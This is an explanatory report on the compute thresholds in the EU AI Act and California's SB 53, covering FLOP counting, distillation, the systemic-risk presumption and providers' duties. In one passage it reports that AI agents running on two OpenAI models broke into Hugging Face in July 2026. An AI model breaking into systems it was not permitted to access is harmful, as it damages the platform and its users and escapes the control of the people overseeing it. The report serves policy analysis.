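# Training-compute tiers in the EU AI Act and California law, and what they constrain once a model runs in many copies

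## What a compute-defined tier is and why lawmakers chose one

A compute-defined tier is a legal category that an artificial intelligence model enters because of the amount of computation used to build it. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models (models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks) take on extra duties once training passes 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Both thresholds count the computation used to build a model, and that count is the same whether one person or a hundred million people later use it.

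### Weights, copies and operations

A model of this kind consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer runs large amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The finished numbers, called weights, can be stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and each running instance of the weights is a copy.

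Suppose a shop uses such a model to answer its customers. One copy is enough on a Sunday night. On Monday morning a thousand customers write in, and the shop's hosting company starts a thousand copies from the same file, each handling a different customer. Inference is paid for by the conversation, so a busy Monday costs more than a quiet one. The developer paid for training once, months earlier, and the model's training compute, which is the total number of operations used to set its weights, stays the same however many copies run.

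The unit for that total is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Chipmakers advertise speeds in FLOP per second, which is a rate rather than a count. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024, Centre for the Governance of AI), an Nvidia A100 processor for AI work performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take some 53,000 of these processors running at full speed for a week.

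In both tiers, the trigger and the duties apply to a model, meaning one set of weights and its versions, and not to each running copy. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models apply whatever the model's eventual use, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A separate part of the Act covers products that contain a model, and its rules do depend on use.

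### The two laws side by side

Article 51 of the Act sets the EU figure, which is still 10^25 in the text as amended up to 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* covers who must comply and from when. The California statute is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the date the statute took effect.

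| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations of training compute |
| Who is bound | The provider: whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | The frontier developer: whoever has trained such a model or begun to; heavier duties for large frontier developers, whose revenue with affiliates passed $500 million in the previous calendar year |
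| Date of application | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before that date, 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, with power to fine since 2 August 2026 | California Attorney General, through civil actions for penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large frontier developers |

In the EU, a model whose training compute exceeds the threshold is presumed to belong in the tier. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the tier. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, and the statute has no procedure for contesting a model's classification.

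### Where the two numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations first had legal force in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government of any current or planned training above that threshold, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For the most part, the order required companies to report on their safety measures but did not prescribe them.

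The American order's general line was above every model then in existence. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler noted, no developer had officially reported a model of that size. The EU AI Act, adopted that same year, set its line ten times lower, at 10^25, which covered the most advanced models already on sale. One developer had confirmed that its model, Inflection-2, was above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. Part of the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore reflects a choice about whom to regulate, not a disagreement over where danger begins, since nobody in 2023 or 2024 could say where that was.

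President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to Congress. California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after objections from the technology industry. He signed a more limited successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 uses the order's compute threshold and its wording, "integer or floating-point operations", but omits its separate threshold for biology.

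Its position there is not entirely secure, because a further Trump order, issued in December 2025, discourages states from regulating AI. California still wants to go further. On 18 November 2026, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state had unveiled recommendations for new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. A day earlier, Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, described SB 53 as the only California law of its kind already binding on developers, because the state's newer audit laws either leave audits voluntary or start later.

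### Why lawmakers picked training compute

The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, so the tier should hold models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release, when people start to work with it, and a duty to assess risk before release needs a trigger that is known beforehand. The EU's legislators therefore used training compute as a stand-in, calling it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They called 10^25 an initial threshold, for the Commission to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

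Developers can estimate the total compute of a large training run before it starts because they reserve processors and money well in advance. That is why an EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who knows the size of a run beforehand can tighten security around the weights during training, when a thief might already want them. Capability tests can't give this early warning because they need a model to test.

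Compute is also a single number that a regulator can check. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, go out of date, and a developer might tune a model to score badly on them while it stays just as capable. Avoiding a compute threshold is harder because, for a given design and training method, less compute generally means a weaker model. Cloud companies that rent out processors can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. California's legislators cared about these same properties. The state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on updating SB 53's definitions, and it must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test would currently do poorly on all three criteria.

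The evidence that training compute is related to what models can do comes from scaling laws. Researchers who trained models of different sizes found that as compute rises, a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls in a fairly predictable way, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. Developers acted on this. The compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the models had improved with it. Heim and Koessler accepted that the correlation is imperfect at every step, including from loss to capability and from capability to risk, and they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Their case also rests on the models of mid-2024, when fine-tuning after the main training run typically added about 1 per cent to the compute, and at most about 14 per cent in any large model that they knew of.

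A compute threshold also tends to limit compliance costs to well-funded developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that the processor time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rental price they acknowledged was optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments. The Commission's questions and answers put the cost of a 10^25 model at tens of millions of euros. At either estimate, a university laboratory or small start-up was unlikely to enter the tier by accident. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature said the law should apply to the most advanced systems and spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that those companies' models may one day also pose catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. A fixed threshold also gradually reaches developers with less money, because the computation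 a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles roughly every two years, by the estimate Heim and Koessler used.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that the results of that scrutiny should determine how each model is treated. They reasoned that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties based on it should be. Notifying a regulator or running an evaluation imposes little burden if the model turns out to be harmless, but they thought developers should be able to drop a burdensome safeguard that proves unnecessary.

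Other fields of law also use numerical thresholds to decide who has extra duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. Like the AI Act's threshold, this one doesn't show whether a given platform is harmful, but it does measure how many people use the platform, while the AI Act's measures only the computation used to train a model.

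*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a companion paper from the same institute, distinguished three kinds of threshold that public debate often conflates. A compute threshold is a number of training operations. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as guiding a person through acquiring a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions about AI, but estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for that. The paper therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability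 thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Under this scheme, compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Both statutes roughly follow this order. In the EU, the compute figure stands in for a capability test, and providers above it must evaluate their models. In California, the figure identifies the developers the law covers, and the large ones must then publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Neither statute has a risk threshold in the full sense. SB 53 comes closest, since it defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This sets the severity, but the law describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

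The EU tier is not purely a filter, because its providers must also mitigate systemic risks and secure their models, beyond submitting to closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler recognized this problem and answered that the detailed codes under the Act could scale these measures to evaluation results, and that a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that the quality of the regime depends less on where the threshold is set than on how models above it are treated.

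### One file, many copies

In July 2026 AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported the intrusion as a test for the Commission, which was days away from being able to fine model providers. The two models' training compute was the same during the break-in as the week before, and the damage came from what running copies did with the tools they had.

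The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers on the Act that a model below the threshold may still pose systemic risk through its reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Some duties in both laws also extend beyond the weights themselves. EU providers must report serious incidents, and California's large frontier developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally. But these duties fall on the maker of one set of weights, and they apply because of how that maker trained it. A model affects the world through its running copies, so it remains an open question how much rules attached to the weights can control once other people have modified or published the weights, or set thousands of copies to work together.

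## How training compute is counted

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, a term its preamble explains only in outline. The total includes computation for anything meant to make a model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run through a very large body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes). The outline leaves unclear whether failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a second model that helped with the first also count.

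The detailed counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission can also amend or withdraw them as practice develops, so a change in the counting rules could move models in or out of the tier while the threshold stays at 10^25.

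### Counting from processor time

The Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute and lets providers choose either, or a method of their own. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of processors, usually GPUs (graphics processing units). L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one processor in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak reached during the run. If a developer mixes chip types, H is an average weighted by the number of chips of each type. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

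One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters (weights). Its model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model, lists 200,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. That is 7.2 × 10^8 processor-seconds, the value used for N × L. Multiplying this by a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and utilisation of 50 per cent gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

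U is the least certain input. The hours come from the model card and the peak speed from the manufacturer, but the Commission assumed the 50 per cent. Processors rarely reach their peak because they wait for data from memory or from one another, for a time that varies by run. If this model's processors averaged 35 per cent of peak, the true total would be 30 per cent below the estimate.

### Counting from the model's design

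The other method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic that the training procedure requires. In a forward pass the model processes some data and makes a prediction, and in a backward pass the computer works out how each weight contributed to the error. Training compute is the number of these full passes multiplied by the operations in each one. For many language models this reduces to a shorthand:

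C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers cut text. D includes repeats, so one model in the Commission's list, which was trained on a set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a D of about 10 trillion. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four.

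The Commission offers this shorthand only for "some dense" large language models. A dense model uses every parameter on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so putting their full parameter count into the formula would give too high a figure. The number of parameters must also be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. As written, this condition is easy to meet, since a twelfth of a million-token input is about 83,000 and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

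Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with its weights open to download, is a dense model of the right kind. It has about 4.05 × 10^11 parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. The sum covers only pre-training. Even if fine-tuning added 14 per cent, the highest share known for a large model in mid-2024, the total would be about 4.3 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold and below California's.

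Anyone with the inputs for both methods can check one against the other. At 50 per cent utilisation, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, using the peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second from the Commission's examples. At 35 per cent, it would take about 30 million. If a developer recorded 60 million, either the processors were idle most of the time or they were doing work that the token count leaves out.

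The Commission's own list puts a language model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated from 370,000 hours on H100s. To reach that total under the other formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list. Utilisation may have been far below the assumed 50 per cent, or the hours may have included other work. The annex doesn't give the model's token count, so a reader can't tell which. The Commission used this list to choose a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all.

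### How far off an estimate may be

Providers' estimates of training compute must be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because providers often have to make the estimate before training is complete. They must also record their method, assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is.

The margin makes no difference for most models. Llama 3.1 405B at 30 per cent more or less would fall between 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold and below California's. The margin matters for a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, since the true total could be on either side of the EU threshold. A provider whose estimate is below that threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout training and any further development of the model, and must notify the Commission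 if the total is going to cross it. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, as in 2.3 × 10^25, though the second digit doesn't mean much when the error can be up to 30 per cent.

A provider that assumed 50 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 35 would exceed the 30 per cent margin of error through that mistake alone. But a provider can check its own processor logs instead of guessing, so the margin is fairly comfortable for the company that ran the training. An outsider's estimate would be remarkably good if it came within 30 per cent.

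### What goes into the total

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only computation that directly updates the weights. For the systemic-risk tier, it counts a cumulative total that, as a general rule, includes all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission treats particular cases under this wider rule.

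| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It directly updates the weights |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples later thrown away | Yes | The developer needed every sample in order to select the best |
| Training behind weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | Those weights become part of the model |
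| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other helper models | No | None given |
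| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None given |

The last exclusion complicates counts based on processor time. Developers often discard a model's intermediate results during training to save memory, then recalculate them later. The hardware formula includes this recalculation unless the provider subtracts it. The formula based on tokens already leaves it out.

The Commission also counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers are stored with fewer digits, so a developer that moves to lower precision can fit more operations into the same hours on the same chips. Its count then rises, although each operation is less precise.

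### Samples that nobody keeps

Suppose a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Under the guidelines, the computation for all 100 samples counts, because the developer could not have picked the 10 without producing the rest.

Under this rule, discarded synthetic data can account for a large part of the total. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters might generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, of which the developer keeps one in ten. Generation needs only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so it takes around 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the same model on the trillion tokens kept takes another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Together that is just over 10^25 FLOP, enough to enter the EU tier before any pre-training is counted. If only the kept samples counted, the total would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

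Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones, has the same structure. The annex doesn't mention it by name, but the attempts are synthetic data that the public can't see, and they contribute to the model's capabilities. On the most natural reading, then, the compute used to generate them counts, including for failed attempts. However, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model that scores the attempts.

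The line between selecting data and experimenting is less clear. Compute used in a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the developer discards the results, since all that carries over is what the staff learned. Suppose a team generates three batches of practice problems with three different prompts and trains on the best batch. It could exclude the other two as failed experiments or count them as rejected samples. At the scale of the example above, that choice could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The Commission asks providers to document their assumptions, and an inspector should look for this one.

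### Distilled and merged models

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers do this routinely, and lawyers have disagreed with the Commission's text about how to count it. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by an international law firm, the count for a distilled or quantised model must take in the FLOP spent on creating the original. (A quantised model is a copy whose weights have been rounded to take up less space.)

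DLA Piper's conclusion is wrong for distillation. The annex lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the things a provider need not include. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk also says that compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't public, but compute used to train the parent model doesn't. The conclusion does hold for a provider's own quantised version of a model. The Commission regards whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so the quantised version keeps the compute of the original.

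Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 10^24 FLOP to have it write training material, and trains a new student model on that material with another 2 × 10^24. The student's total is 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold, although it learned from a model trained with five times the threshold. This total includes the compute used to generate the material but not the compute used to train the parent, so it doesn't reflect how much the parent's training helped the student. How capable such students turn out to be is a separate question.

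The result changes if the company builds the student out of the parent's weights, for example by removing some of them and training the rest further. When a developer merges existing weights, averages them or uses them as a starting point, the compute used to train those weights counts. The student's total would then include the parent's 5 × 10^25, which would put it in the tier. A provider calculating its total therefore has to check whether its new model reused weights or only outputs. If it used only outputs, the compute used to generate private outputs counts, and public outputs add nothing.

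Merging can also put a model over the threshold even if each original model was below it. If a developer trains two models separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers more often merge variants fine-tuned from one shared base. Counting the base once seems the sensible reading, since the computation happened once, but the annex doesn't address this case.

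A model's total training compute can keep growing after release, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. A system released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore enter the tier through further training, even if its name never changes. If another company does the further training, a different test determines who is responsible for the result.

### California's single sentence

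Under SB 53, the count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The statute covers counting in a single sentence, with no formula, margin of error or list of exclusions.

The sentence is clearer than the EU annex in one respect, because it names reinforcement learning. The law also counts integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), so a developer can't shrink its total by switching number formats. But the sentence leaves open whether generating synthetic data is part of a training run, whether discarded samples count, and how to treat merged or distilled models. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations in training and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but a California developer that left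 out data generation would count 9 × 10^25 and conclude that the law didn't apply to it.

Companies can use the EU's rules to calculate their California total, and those that sell in both places already have the figure. Until the state adopts a method, a developer just under the threshold has a reason to read the law's wording narrowly, and a court might be the first body to reject that reading. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on the law's definitions would be an obvious place to settle the question sooner.

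### Who has the figures

The developer knows how many parameters its model has, how many tokens it used, which processors ran and for how long. Under the AI Act, providers must record the computational resources and energy used in training as part of technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, can request. According to the European Commission, providers of models released under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from this unless the model poses systemic risk. So a developer of open models that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 operations may have no such documentation for the AI Office to request, although that total is close enough to the 10^25 threshold to deserve checking.

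A provider above the threshold must send the European Commission its compute estimate and explain how it calculated it. Providers submit these notifications through EU SEND, a document platform. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says the platform keeps the information confidential, so the filing doesn't make the figure public.

Outsiders can sometimes calculate training compute themselves. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and if the developer has also published the number of training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, they can quickly apply the formula. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of notable models, uses the same two approaches where developers have disclosed enough, and gives its estimates confidence ratings.

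Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and leading developers of closed models have mostly kept such details to themselves since. There appears to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, because even guesses that are fairly tight for someone with no access to the company give a wide range. Suppose a well-informed outsider believes that a developer used 50,000 to 100,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. The total could then be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the outsider can be sure that the model is in the EU tier but can't say whether it is in California's.

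The real uncertainty is wider than that, because much of the computation may now go into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which don't change the parameter count. Companies also use their processors to serve customers and run experiments that fall outside the total, so the size of a data centre isn't enough to work out how much of its time went to training.

Regulators need better evidence than this. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published an outside study of the problem by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They set out the same two estimation methods and call for standard ways of applying them, especially to complex model designs. For runs that a developer has declared, they discuss checking whether different measurements agree, as can be done with the hours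 and tokens for Llama 3.1. An inspector with the processor logs, the token count and the electricity use would be hard to fool by much, because a false figure for one would have to fit the other two.

An undeclared run leaves no paperwork to compare, so the study considers monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to discover that a run took place. Whistleblowers are probably the better source on whether a run stayed under a threshold, because an engineer inside the company knows what a cluster was doing, while an outside observer can see only how long it was busy.

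## How the EU systemic-risk tier works

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act determine what a company must do once it has estimated a model's training compute. For example, a company planning a general-purpose model that will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, four times the EU threshold, would start dealing with the Commission before training begins.

### The presumption and the notification

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but training compute is not itself the test. On a literal reading, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP also belongs in the tier as soon as it matches the most advanced models.

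Nobody has an agreed way to apply that literal reading yet. Article 51 calls for measuring capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, which the Commission is supposed to specify in delegated acts (secondary laws it can adopt itself). Until it does, as the Commission acknowledged in its guidelines, a provider has to notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold or results from heavy modification of a model already in the tier. The wait may be long, because in February 2026 the Commission planned to set aside work on systemic-risk criteria for that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That report drew on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. For now, a small model that matches the most capable ones enters the tier in practice only if the Commission notices it and acts.

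The company that plans to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP does not face that ambiguity. The Commission expects a provider to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, so the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission may pass before the model exists.

Under Article 52, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if the provider did not notify it. The provider's duties then date back to when the model first met the condition, and the Commission can also fine the provider for failing to notify it.

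### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones, which the provider can support with benchmark scores or, if the model hasn't been trained yet, forecasts from smaller versions. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data, expected use of tools and anything else that bears on its capability.

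A provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a high bar. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model used 4 × 10^25.

The Commission assesses high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model. Inflection-2, which was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, was close to the leading models of late 2023, but a model with the same abilities would be far behind the leading models of 2026. The compute threshold, which stands in for this standard, stays the same until the Commission changes it, and more models cross it every year. As a result, the tier increasingly includes models that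 aren't among the most advanced.

Under Article 52, a provider of a new but unremarkable model can at least try a rebuttal when it notifies the Commission. A provider whose model was among the best at notification but has since fallen behind has fewer options, because providers can request a later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. There is a reasonable case for keeping an old model in the tier, because it can still do whatever harm it could do in 2024 after a better model comes out. But that case also counts against the moving standard, because a dangerous capability is also dangerous in a newly trained model that would now rank twentieth.

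Planned safeguards don't help a provider get out of the tier. Suppose a company's model can give expert help with a biological weapon, and the company plans to train it to refuse such requests. The Commission would still treat the model as posing systemic risk and keep it in the tier, where the company can count the refusals towards its duty to reduce risk. This makes sense, because a company that could leave the tier by promising a safeguard would no longer have to test whether the safeguard worked, or protect the weights from a thief who could remove it.

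This leaves little room for a provider to argue that its model is highly capable but harmless. The guidelines allow such an argument in principle but give no example of one that would succeed.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must show it a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if the finished model performs much better than forecast, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

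### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement. It bases the decision on an overall assessment of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
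- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous and scalable it is and what tools it has access to;
- its reach in the EU's internal market, which the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model;
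- the number of registered end users.

The Annex lists criteria without weights or a formula, so having 10,000 business users isn't enough to put a model in the tier. It establishes only that the model's reach is high, which is one of the criteria. If reach alone decided it, many mediocre chatbots would qualify, because 10,000 is a small number of business users for a model that companies can rent online.

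A provider could challenge a designation based purely on its model's popularity. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, which seems to cover a weaker model with an enormous audience. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider could argue that its model has no such capabilities. The Court of Justice would have to decide which wording governs.

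The criteria let the European Commission consider AI agents, which are models set up to take actions as well as produce text. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. This is the closest the tier comes to a trigger based on what a model does when it runs, but it applies only if an official decides to use it.

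The duties apply to a designated provider from when the Commission informs it, and they apply retroactively only if the provider had hidden a model above the threshold. The provider can ask for reassessment from six months after designation if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

### Which uses count as placing on the market

The duties fall on providers, which are companies that place a model on the EU market. A company can do this by selling online access to the model, releasing its weights for download, offering it through a cloud service, or building it into a chatbot or phone app. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties and must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

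A developer can avoid the Act's obligations for a model by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market from its distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider and is responsible for the model even though it didn't train it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that runs fraud checks for a European payment service would probably qualify, but one that tidies a company's meeting notes probably wouldn't, as long as it was below the systemic-risk tier.

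The exception for internal use does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission set out this exception in its 2024 questions and answers for providers that build their own model into their own AI system. It applies only if the processes are purely internal and not essential to anything the company supplies, people's rights are unaffected, and the model is not one with systemic risk. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP fails the last condition whatever it is used for.

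The Act is hard to apply to a California developer that uses its newest model for its own research for six months before releasing anything. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its duties are tied to the Union market, and this developer has done nothing in Europe. Yet the Commission expects notification before training ends, and it counts the model's lifecycle, during which the provider must keep assessing risk, from the start of the large pre-training run. These positions are consistent if the developer means to sell the model in Europe eventually, because the duties then apply to preparations for a launch. If it never means to sell the model there, it is doubtful that the Act applies, even if the model is dangerous inside the company.

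A model can be in the tier even if its weights are public. Below the tier, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation for regulators, the information for companies that build on the model, and, if it is based outside the EU, the EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. An open-source model in the tier is subject to all of the duties. Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to be in the tier although anyone can download it. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model in 2024.

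The Commission applies that later deadline to a model's entire lifecycle, including whatever the provider later builds from the same pre-training run. A provider that keeps improving a model it released before August 2025 could therefore argue that it has until 2027 to bring the newest version into compliance too.

### What the provider has to do

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties beyond those for ordinary general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must document serious incidents and report them to the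 AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is too high. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses both questions. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states judged it adequate in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to this tier and works roughly as follows for the company with the 4 × 10^25 model.

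1. The company writes a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The framework defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and the safeguards that each tier requires.
2. It identifies the systemic risks that the model might pose. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others and describe how each could come about.
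3. It tests the model. Testers have to draw out what the model can really do, at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and under the conditions in which people will use it, including the same tools and surrounding software. The chapter generally calls for independent outside evaluators too.
4. It compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
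5. It applies the safeguards, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for, or opening access in stages. It also secures the weights against insiders and outside attackers, at a minimum those that aren't states.
6. It sends the AI Office a model report by the release date that explains the risks and why it considers them acceptable.
7. It monitors the model after release and updates the report when something important changes.

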